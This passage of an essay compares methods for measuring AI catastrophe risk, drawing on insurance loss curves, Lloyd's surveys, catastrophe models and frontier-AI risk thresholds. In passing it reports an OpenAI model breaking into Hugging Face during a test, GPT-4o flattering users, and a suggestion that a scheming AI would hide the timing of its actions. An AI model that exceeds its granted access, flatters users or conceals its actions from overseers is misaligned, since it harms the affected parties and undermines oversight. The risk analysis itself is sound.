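Unlike an F-N curve, which counts events, this curve counts years. The table has five events of $30 million or more, or 0.5 a year, but only four years with total losses that high. The difference nearly disappears for rare disasters, because two seldom happen in the same year. Insurers also draw a version using each year's largest single event, because some of their reinsurance pays out by event.

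The 1-in-10 loss is the amount that yearly claims have a 10% chance of reaching, here $300 million. Insurers also want to know the average loss in years at least that bad. Only one of the ten years here is that bad, so the average is also $300 million. In a catalogue of 100,000 years, the average would cover the worst 10,000.

The 1-in-5 loss is $100 million, and the average loss in the two years that reach it is $200 million. If the disaster in year 5 had cost $3 billion instead of $300 million, the 1-in-5 loss would still be $100 million, but the average would be $1.55 billion. An analyst who reports only a 1-in-5 or 1-in-100 loss can therefore hide almost any catastrophe beyond that point.

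### Verisk's figures for the world

Verisk estimates that insured losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year worldwide. Losses in any given year have a 5% chance of reaching $309 billion, a 1% chance of reaching $477 billion, and a 0.4% chance of reaching $606 billion.

| Region | Average annual insured loss | 1-in-100 loss | Share of economic loss insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | $10 billion | $58 billion | 14% |
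| Europe | $24 billion | $101 billion | 22% |
| Latin America | $7 billion | $67 billion | 33% |
| North America | $124 billion | $433 billion | 53% |
| Oceania | $5 billion | $35 billion | 46% |
| World | $171 billion | $477 billion | 38% |

The regions' average losses add up to the world average, apart from rounding. But their 1-in-100 losses add up to $694 billion, compared with $477 billion for the world as a whole, because a terrible year in Europe rarely coincides with one in Asia. A global insurer therefore needs much less capital than five regional insurers that together cover the same customers.

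Even these estimates can change a lot in a few years. Verisk's estimate of average annual insured losses has nearly doubled from $87 billion in 2021. Growth in property values, about 7% a year in the countries Verisk models, explains less than half of the rise. The rest comes from changes such as new models and better data. Actual insured losses over the last five years were lower than estimated, averaging $139 billion a year, which Verisk attributes to luck. That may be right, but five years is too short a period to tell whether losses were unusually low or the model overestimates them.

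### The 1-in-200 rule and Lloyd's disaster scenarios

Rules in the European Union and Britain require insurers to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% probability of surviving the next year, which means being able to absorb a 1-in-200 loss. This requirement resembles the single point that Britain's safety regulator marked on the F-N graph. But an insurer can comply by raising more capital without reducing its risk, whereas a chemical plant has to reduce its risk to meet the safety standard.

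Under the 1-in-200 rule, the size of losses beyond that point makes no difference. Swiss regulators avoid this problem by using the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

Lloyd's of London, a market in which dozens of insurers share large risks, adds a check that does not depend on probabilities. It gives its insurers a common set of disasters, such as a hurricane hitting Miami or an earthquake in Los Angeles, and each works out what it would have to pay. Because they all use the same disasters, Lloyd's can add up their estimates and find a concentration of risk that no single insurer would notice. A regulator could do the same for AI by asking hospitals, banks and power companies what they would lose if a particular model failed for a week.

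### Why the method works for storms

Modellers have long records of storms and earthquakes, and they can test their models on hundreds of past events. Physics also limits how bad a storm can be, because its energy comes from warm water, and the damage can't exceed the value of what is in its path.

As a result, losses grow slowly as events become rarer. Verisk's 1-in-250 loss is 12.5 times less likely than its 1-in-20 loss but only about twice as large. The curve has a tail exponent of about 3.75 between those points. Clauset's analysis of wars gave an exponent of about 0.5, at which an event 12.5 times less likely would be about 156 times as large.

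Insurers also rely on losses in different places being largely independent. A company with too many customers in Florida can sell policies in Japan, which the same hurricane can't reach. The losses aren't fully independent, because El Niño shifts the risk of storms and floods across several continents at once. Gao criticises modellers for building a separate model for each region and hazard and then setting the links between them by hand. He proposes running an AI weather model continuously to generate storms around the world together, though he has tested only the first stage, on 50 simulated years.

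### Does AI speed up old attacks or create new events?

For AI, the nearest equivalent of a storm model is a model of cyberattacks. CyberCube, which sells these models to insurers, argued in an April 2026 report that insurers treat AI as something that multiplies known threats rather than as a separate class of risk, according to Insurance Times (2026). This is the view of a vendor that gains if insurers decide they need new models, but its own catastrophe model works in a similar way. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* describes a "High" setting that simulates more frequent attacks for periods when attacks become easier.

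Raising the frequency of events increases the average annual loss, but it doesn't add kinds of disaster that are missing from the catalogue. If every event in the invented table became twice as frequent, the average annual loss would double to $100 million, but the largest event would still cost $300 million.

CyberCube later went further with a framework, *Machine State of Mind*, in which Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum sort AI losses into six families. They argue that AI differs from ordinary cyber risk because it can cause harm while working as designed and without an attacker.

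| Event family | One of CyberCube's examples |
|---|---|
| Legal exposure from how the AI was made | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books |
| Wrong output that a person then uses | Deloitte's partial refund of an Australian government report, costing about A$440,000, with invented citations |
| Wrong decision by the AI itself | An OpenAI model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 |
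| Physical damage or injury | A $243 million award against Tesla after a fatal crash on Autopilot |
| Attackers exploiting people or machines | A deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million |
| Failure or withdrawal of a shared AI service | The withdrawal of Anthropic's model Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026 |

The framework is only the beginning of a catastrophe model, because it lists types of event without their frequencies or a way to convert an event into a loss. One reason for these gaps, according to Laux and colleagues, is that an insurer scanning a company's network from outside may find that it uses Claude, Anthropic's model, but can't easily find out what for. The use matters because a failure could cost millions if the model approves payments but little if it drafts newsletters. Storm modellers don't have this problem, because a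 building's location and construction are fairly easy to record.

### What Lloyd's underwriters expect

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, had no claims data to use, so it surveyed its members in 2025. It wrote 65 scenarios of losses from AI and received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, who decide which risks to accept. Only four scenarios received enough responses to analyse, and some of those had as few as six.

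| Scenario | Plausibility (1–5) | Loss relative to policy limit (1–5) | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's client bad advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| AI malfunction stops a company's systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Self-driving car injures its passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Recall of a defective product that AI designed or made | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

The last column is not an expected loss, because the plausibility score mostly reflects how widely customers already use AI in that way, not how often losses happen. The size score is a share of the policy limit, so a $1 million loss under a $1 million policy would score 5, while a $10 million loss under a $100 million policy would score near the bottom. The ranking may help an underwriter decide which policies to review, but it can't show which scenario does the most harm.

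In the survey as a whole, only 18% of responses called customers' management of AI risk inadequate. This confidence rests on little evidence, because many respondents also said the questions were hard to answer, as insurers collect little information on how customers use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares the result with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, but the contrast is still a reason to doubt the respondents' confidence.

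### Silent cover, exclusions and limits

Most insurance for AI losses is unintentional. A policy written for professional mistakes or cyberattacks may neither mention nor exclude AI, and a court may later decide that it covers a loss caused by a chatbot. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Insurers haven't set a price for it, so a low premium on such a policy isn't evidence that the AI risk is low.

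Insurers are now removing some of this cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes standard clauses from Verisk, available since January 2026, that let US insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms.

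Others sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla offers liability cover of up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. The larger amount is a twentieth of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as catastrophic under California's law.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gives 1,430 combinations. In their public materials, insurers promise cover for 243 of these, leave it unclear for 127 and exclude it for 91. For the remaining 969, insurers have no public position or the combination does not apply. The figure of 243 is probably too high, because the researchers counted what insurers advertise, and the contracts may cover less.

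They also describe a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, which found little connection between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven products cover model drift, in which a model gradually becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. Drift is easy to miss and rarely makes the news, so some cases have surely gone unrecorded. Even so, ranking AI harms by the amount of insurance on sale would put drift far too high.

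### Why insurers struggle with failures that clients share

Leung and colleagues use six criteria to judge whether a risk is insurable. Losses should happen by chance, insurers should be able to estimate them, and different customers' losses should be independent. The largest possible loss should be limited, customers should be able to afford the premium, and the insured should not cause the loss on purpose. Invented answers from a chatbot meet all six criteria reasonably well, but the failure of an AI model that thousands of customers share does not meet the criteria of independence, limited loss and affordable premiums.

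Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. Expected claims are $100 million a year, or $10,000 per policy. If the claims are independent, the 1-in-200 loss is about $127 million, so the insurer needs $27 million beyond what it collects for expected claims. If all the customers use one model and it always fails for everyone at once, expected claims are the same, but there is a 1% chance of paying $10 billion, so the insurer needs $9.9 billion beyond what it collects.

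If investors want 8% a year for putting that capital at risk, each premium rises by about $216 in the independent case and $79,200 in the shared one. Few customers would pay almost $90,000 a year for a policy with an expected claim of $10,000.

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of business AI. In 2025 OpenAI made a change to GPT-4o that caused it to flatter users, and withdrew the change a week later. Every product built on that version could have inherited the fault. A single court ruling that widens developers' liability could also bring many claims at once, even against developers whose models have nothing in common.

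Total failure of every customer is an extreme case, though. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most developers keep a second provider ready. Insurers can also cover some shared failures, depending on their size. For example, they could absorb their share of the losses from the CrowdStrike failure of 2024. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could manage an AI catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. For larger losses, Trout and colleagues expect governments to provide most of the money.

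The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, emphasises other obstacles, including the size of the largest losses and the fact that customers know more about their AI than insurers do. In its survey, companies that used generative AI heavily or had already experienced a serious incident were more interested in buying cover. If the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy, a premium based on the average company will be too low.

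Leung and colleagues compare several ways to pay for shared failures. Insurers could put money into a common pool, as they do for terrorism. They could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind passes a certain speed, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent measure for AI. The length of an outage may be a poor measure, because a ten-hour outage might cost customers almost nothing, while a subtle error that lasts for months could ruin some of them without any outage.

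Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, and that is a reason to discount his optimism somewhat. He and his co-authors believe that large companies could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents, set common standards and test customers' systems. But they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures at the companies that supply AI models, so even customers with that much cover might have no protection against the failure that worries insurers most.

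They doubt that insurers can wait for claims data. By their account, the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. They propose basing prices partly on repeated tests of each customer's system. This makes sense for mistakes by the system itself, but for attacks an insurer would still have to estimate how often someone will attempt one.

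### Imagined scenarios and the compound Poisson model

A catalogue of AI disasters can't start from a few hundred historical records. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. The paper's precedent is a yearly exercise for US terrorism insurance. In one scenario, a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium across the city. Every large insurer must estimate what it would pay for the damage, lost business and injured workers.

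The estimates go into a compound Poisson model, a standard tool in insurance. Total losses over *t* years are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events, which arrive independently at a steady average rate of λ a year. Each Z is the loss from one event, drawn from the same range of possible losses whatever the number of events. If the average loss per event is ξ and its standard deviation is σ, then

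average total = λ × t × ξ

variance of total = λ × t × (σ² + ξ²)

(One equation in the paper leaves out the square on ξ, but later ones include it.)

Suppose underwriters expect an AI-run attack on a payment network once in 50 years, with an average loss of $5 billion and a standard deviation of $10 billion. The average annual loss is 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million. The variance of the yearly total, in billions of dollars squared, is 0.02 × (10² + 5²) = 2.5, so the standard deviation is about $1.6 billion, 16 times the average annual loss. To draw an exceedance probability curve, a computer can simulate 100,000 years, picking a number of attacks for each year and a loss for each attack, and then sort the years as in the ten-year table.

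Independent kinds of event can simply be added together, so every missing scenario lowers the total. Carpenter and colleagues write π for the chance that an analyst would have thought of a scenario without the exercise. On average, an analyst who skips the exercise then underestimates yearly losses by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If π is 30% for the payment attack, the gap is $70 million a year. The exercise can't help with events that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues leave those out of the comparison.

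They separate the writers from the underwriters partly because a vivid story can make a disaster seem likely, and an underwriter who didn't help write it may find it easier to give it a low probability. The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of this plan, since it asks insurers to estimate what the Atlanta bomb would cost but not how likely it is. The probability is harder to estimate, because the chance of a bomb at that corner at 11 o'clock on a given Tuesday is practically zero. Underwriters would have to estimate the chance of a whole class of attacks and decide whether Atlanta is a typical case. If two scenarios belong to the same class, adding them counts some of the risk twice.

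The model also allows for errors in underwriters' loss estimates, but only if they average zero. They might not, because underwriters share a profession and its data and may all be too optimistic. A steady rate λ also doesn't fit attackers who copy one another, although Carpenter and colleagues suggest it could suit a scheming AI model, which would avoid making the timing of its actions predictable.

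### What insurance figures leave out

Insured losses leave out much of the harm because of policy terms. If an AI agent causes $400 million of damage and the company that used it has $50 million of cover, the insured loss is $50 million. It would still be $50 million if the agent caused $4 billion of damage.

Exclusions can remove an event from insured losses entirely. Most policies exclude war, and since 2023 Lloyd's has required specialist cyber policies to exclude state attacks that seriously impair another state's ability to function. An AI-run attack by a state that shut down another country's power grid could therefore add less to insured losses than a series of ordinary frauds.

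Insured losses also leave out what uninsured people lose. Floods in Texas in July 2025 killed more than 130 people and did about $1.1 billion of damage to homes. Verisk notes that only 2.5% of properties in Kerr County had flood insurance, so families bore most of the cost. Property losses do not count the deaths.

A liability loss includes a death only if someone can be made to pay for it, and the payment often depends on what the victim would have earned, so a retired woman's death may cost an insurer much less than a banker's. A death caused by a chatbot's advice costs the insurer nothing if nobody can prove which chatbot gave it. Trout and colleagues note that insurers have no interest in widely spread social harms, because nobody can sue over them. A forged video that changes an election would probably add nothing to the measured loss.

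### When a wrong estimate costs money

However, an insurer that underestimates a risk it covers loses its own money, while someone who fills in a survey or scores a harm from 1 to 5 loses nothing by being wrong. Trout and colleagues make a similar complaint about firms that certify AI systems. The prospect of paying claims has also led insurers to improve safety. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment that might start fires, and researchers later used insurers' records of malpractice claims to make anaesthesia safer.

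A price can therefore indicate how likely the insurer thinks a loss is. If an insurer charges $500,000 a year for $50 million of cover, it can expect a profit only if it believes the chance of paying the full amount is below 1%. A regulator could ask insurers that cover AI for such prices, broken down by type of harm, and compare them with the developers' own estimates.

Insurers' incentives are still imperfect. Competition can push an insurer to charge less than it believes the risk warrants. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers bury damaging information to avoid lawsuits, which makes future accidents harder to predict.

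The discipline is also weakest for the largest disasters. An insurer that charges too little to cover everyday fraud finds out within a year or two, but one that ignores a 1-in-200-year catastrophe has an 86% chance of going 30 years without a claim from it, and meanwhile can undercut competitors that charge for the risk. If the catastrophe does come, the insurer can lose no more than its capital, and its customers or the government bear the rest.

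## Running AI scenarios through all three methods

The three methods can rank the same AI risks differently. The scenarios in this section are invented, and their figures cover only the harm that AI adds. In the outbreak scenario, a model helps someone release an engineered disease. In the cyberattack scenario, a model shuts down a country's power and payment systems. The everyday harms are fraud and compulsive chatbot use, which happen every year.

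| | Outbreak | Cyberattack | Everyday harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100 years | Every year |
| Deaths | 1 million | 500 | 200, one at a time |
| Life-years lost per death | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Ill health | None counted | None counted | 2 million people for half a year, at a weight of 0.05 |
| Cost | $5 trillion | $200 billion | $20 billion |

Multiplying each harm by its frequency gives the yearly averages. For example, the everyday harms come to 200 × 40 = 8,000 life-years lost plus 2 million × 0.5 × 0.05 = 50,000 DALYs of ill health. The F-N comparison uses the neutral line through the British point, 0.01/N.

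| Measure | Outbreak | Cyberattack | Everyday harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency as a multiple of the British limit | 10,000 | About 500 | Not on the graph |
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 5 | 200 |
| DALYs a year | 3,000 | 50 | 58,000 |
| Average annual loss | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Contribution to the 1-in-200 loss | None | $200 billion | $20 billion |

Each scenario ranks worst by at least one measure. The outbreak is worst on the F-N graph, and the everyday harms are worst by all three averages. The cyberattack contributes most to the 1-in-200 loss, which European and British insurers must be able to absorb. The attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, above the 0.5% threshold for that loss, while the outbreak is too rare to affect the figure.

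### Why the order changes

The everyday harms don't appear on the F-N graph because the British point covers accidents that kill 50 or more people, and these people die one at a time. But if one design fault in one chatbot causes many of the deaths, an analyst could reasonably group them. An event that killed 200 people every year would be 20,000 times over the line, twice as far over as the outbreak.

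That factor of two equals the ratio of expected deaths, 200 to 100. When a hazard has only one size of event, its multiple of the neutral limit is its expected deaths divided by 0.01. Unless the regulator is averse to large accidents, the F-N graph therefore puts the outbreak first only because it omits the everyday harms. With the everyday deaths grouped, any aversion exponent above about 1.08 puts the outbreak first again. On the Dutch line, which has an exponent of 2, the outbreak is 100 billion times over the limit and the everyday harms are 40 million times over.

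Ill health accounts for most of the everyday harms' lead over the outbreak in DALYs. Without it, the everyday harms would still lead, but by 8,000 to 3,000. The weight of 0.05 could also easily be several times too high, as the weights for gambling probably were. At 0.01, the everyday total would fall from 58,000 to 18,000.

The outbreak's total is too low, because an outbreak that kills a million people would leave many others ill. If 20 million survivors had a condition with a disability weight of 0.2 for five years, the total would rise from 3,000 to 5,000 DALYs a year, which isn't enough to change the order.

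The outbreak comes last by average annual loss partly because its $5 trillion leaves out the value of the deaths. Valuing each death at $11 million would add $11 trillion and bring the yearly average to $1.6 billion, still slightly below the cyberattack's. The other two figures depend on what the analyst counts as a loss. If criminals take $18 billion of the $20 billion in everyday harms, an economist who leaves out transfers would count only $2 billion, the same as for the cyberattack. An analyst who counted only property damage, as under the California and New York laws, would put the cyberattack's loss close to zero, since nearly all of its cost would be lost income.

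### If the outbreak is ten times more or less likely

Nobody knows the yearly chance of an AI-assisted outbreak to within a factor of ten, so the table shows how the outbreak's rank among the three scenarios changes with that chance.

| Yearly chance of the outbreak | Expected deaths | DALYs | Average annual loss | Multiple of the British limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 (first) | 30,000 (second) | $5 billion (second) | 100,000 (first) |
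| 1 in 10,000 | 100 (second) | 3,000 (second) | $0.5 billion (third) | 10,000 (first) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 (second) | 300 (second) | $0.05 billion (third) | 1,000 (first) |

The ranking by deaths changes most easily, because the outbreak would overtake the everyday harms if it were just over twice as frequent as originally estimated. It would have to be about 19 times as frequent to overtake them in DALYs, and 40 times in dollars. On the F-N graph, the outbreak ranks above the cyberattack as long as it happens at least once every 200,000 years.

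These break-even points are often more useful than the estimates. An expert who can't choose between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 may still be confident that the chance is below one in 600, which means the everyday harms rank first by DALYs.

### Six levels of harm on one scale

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published attempt to put AI harms on one scale. It adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace, and sorts harms into six levels of severity. Most of these levels have figures attached, unlike the scores from 1 to 5 in incident databases.

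| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | People out of work for a year or more, at least | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | $10 million |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | $10 million |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | $10 million |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | $1 million |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | $10 million |
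| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people can't earn enough to live | $0.8 million |

Wisakanto and colleagues first set the range of deaths for each level. They multiplied successive Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it, starting from 21. This gives 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270 and so on, and they rounded the results. The levels therefore get wider as harms get worse, from a 35-fold range of deaths at level 2 to more than 140-fold at level 5. They chose this widening scale because, they say, harm from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global one.

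They then converted the deaths into equivalent levels of other harms. At most levels, one death equals $10 million of damage or about 300 people out of work for a year, so one person's year of unemployment counts as roughly $33,000 of damage. US agencies value preventing a death at close to $10 million, but the paper gives no basis for either rate.

Two of the figures look like mistakes. The pattern would give $400 billion at level 4, not $40 billion, and about a billion people out of work at level 5, not 15,000. Level 6 also breaks the pattern, but that may be deliberate, because 500 million deaths at $10 million each would come to more than all the wealth in the world.

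An assessor rates a scenario by looking up its severity level and likelihood band on a grid, which gives a risk level from 0 to 9. There are nine likelihood bands, most of them a factor of ten wide. The next table shows the ratings for the three invented scenarios. The outbreak and the cyberattack each fall exactly on the boundary between two bands, and the table uses the higher one.

| | Outbreak | Cyberattack | Everyday harms |
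|---|---|---|---|
| Severity by deaths | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Severity by damage | 4 | 4 (3 if level 4 starts at $400 billion) | 3 |
| Risk level by deaths | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Risk level by damage | 5 | 7 (6 if level 4 starts at $400 billion) | 7 |

All three scenarios get the same risk level when measured by deaths, although their expected deaths range from 5 to 200 a year. Bands this wide are too coarse for dividing a budget, but they are a reasonable way to avoid false precision when nobody has good data, and they would still separate any of these scenarios from a trivial one. The apparent slip also matters because it determines whether the cyberattack ties with the everyday harms or ranks below them.

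The scale also has examples of conflict, environmental damage and social disruption at each level. The Iraq War and Brexit both appear at level 4, alongside 40,000 deaths. Many people would reject that comparison, but they can do so only because the scale makes it explicit.

### Shared units and the safety budget

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that shared units would help companies spend their safety budgets consistently. A company that measures both cyber and biological risks in expected deaths or dollars can hold both to the same limit. If it instead sets a separate capability threshold for each, it may accept far more risk from one than the other without noticing.

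They concede that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates alone, with no limit attached. A limit commits the company in advance, which makes it harder to see an estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable. But a limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One of their remedies is to have different people estimate each stage of a biological attack, so that nobody can easily steer the total.

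Using a shared unit makes spending consistent, but which harms get funded still depends on the unit chosen. Suppose a year of one tester's work would cut the outbreak's frequency by 1%, the cyberattack's frequency by 10%, and the everyday harms by 0.1%.

| Where the tester works | Expected deaths prevented | DALYs prevented | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 1 | 30 | $5 million |
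| Cyberattack | 0.5 | 5 | $200 million |
| Everyday harms | 0.2 | 58 | $20 million |

A manager who counts deaths would assign the tester to the outbreak, one who counts DALYs to the everyday harms, and one who counts dollars to the cyberattack. The order of priorities also differs from the order of total harms, because spending decisions depend on how much harm the work would remove. The everyday harms cause the most expected deaths, but the tester would prevent the fewest deaths there.

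Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to rely on such calculations alone, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. They recommend using risk limits mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds, as one consideration among several.

### Companies without a stated risk tolerance

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance, the level of risk that must not be exceeded. Without one, a company can't hold different risks to the same limit. They recommend stating the tolerance as a probability and a severity, for example a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft.

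*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies and found the same gap, with none combining severity and probability. xAI came fairly close, with a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But it gave no probability, so the outbreak and the cyberattack would both meet its description even if they were a million times less likely. Google DeepMind expressly declined to attach criteria for acceptable risk to its thresholds for misaligned models. Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

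*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) reported that developers still mostly used capability thresholds instead of limits on likelihood and severity. Developers also tended to judge each risk separately, and their policies often gave no criteria for judging the total risk.

These three reviews are not fully independent. SaferAI produced the first two and scored the companies against criteria derived from its own framework. One of its researchers, Henry Papadatos, is an author of all three. But readers can easily check the central finding by looking for a probability in each policy.

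The finding applies to the policy versions the reviewers read. Anthropic released a new version in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had finished scoring, and OpenAI has since announced a rewrite of its own. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework also lacks a number for acceptable probability.

### One number or several columns

After estimating deaths, ill health and money lost, an analyst can combine them into one number or keep them separate, with a limit for each.

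Combining deaths and financial losses into one figure requires a dollar value for each death. At $10 million a death, the rate in the six-level scale, the outbreak costs $1.5 billion a year, the cyberattack $2.05 billion and the everyday harms $22 billion, leaving out ill health. At $20 million a death, the outbreak costs more than the cyberattack, $2.5 billion against $2.1 billion. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 implied the lower rate and the final text implies the higher one, so an amendment that nobody meant as a price for a life would be enough to reverse the order of the two.

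Setting a budget requires a single number. That number covers every harm at once, and anyone who dislikes the exchange rate between harms can see it and try another. A single number also keeps results from depending on how people divide up a risk. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the others would have failed the old test, but it passes the new one because its total is 70 in a million.

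The rocket limits were easy to combine because they already used the same measure of risk. Combining AI harms into one number also allows trades that many people would refuse. Some safety engineers accept a higher risk in one place if a company reduces risk at least as much elsewhere, a principle known as "globally at least equivalent". At $10 million a death, a developer that cut the everyday harms by 1% could let the outbreak become almost 15% more likely and report no increase in total harm, even though the people who died in the outbreak would get nothing from the reduction in fraud.

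Separate columns prevent that trade. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a single figure for a whole system hides how its risks differ and interact. They report results by type of harm, but also show the highest risk level found anywhere. Using the highest level keeps mild scenarios from diluting a severe one, but it gives a system with ten scenarios at level 7 the same rating as a system with one. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards call for comparable scales but don't require a single value.

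Suppose a regulator limits average yearly harm to 50 deaths, 20,000 DALYs and $10 billion in losses, and also limits events with 100 or more deaths to one in 1,000 years. Every scenario would then need action. The outbreak exceeds the limit on average deaths, and the everyday harms exceed all three limits on averages. The cyberattack stays within those three but is ten times too frequent for the limit on large events.

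The columns have to apply to every kind of risk. Campos and colleagues suggest that limits could differ by field, measured in economic damage for cyber risks and in casualties for biological ones. Under such limits, the cyberattack's 500 deaths would not count against any limit.

Separate limits for each type of harm also imply exchange rates. A regulator who treats 50 deaths and $10 billion in losses as equally unacceptable has implicitly priced a death at $200 million. Separate limits also share a weakness with F-N limit lines, since a product just below every limit passes while one with 51 expected deaths and no other harm fails. The limits can also be nearly arbitrary. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

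Ziosi and colleagues list it as an open problem whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. If each risk has its own limit, exceeding one is enough to make the model unacceptable. That seems right for a risk like the outbreak, because success against fraud does not help the people an outbreak would kill. But once all three scenarios have failed, the manager can't use the columns to decide where to send the tester.

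Putting a single dollar value on each option can settle that, and the exchange rate between deaths and dollars may matter less here than it did for the totals. At $10 million a death, a year of the tester's work is worth $15 million if spent on the outbreak, $205 million on the cyberattack and $22 million on the everyday harms. Valuing the ill health at $275,000 per DALY would add about $14 million to the figure for everyday harms. The outbreak would become the best choice only if preventing a death were worth more than $390 million, so the manager can assign the tester to the cyberattack without first settling what a life is worth.
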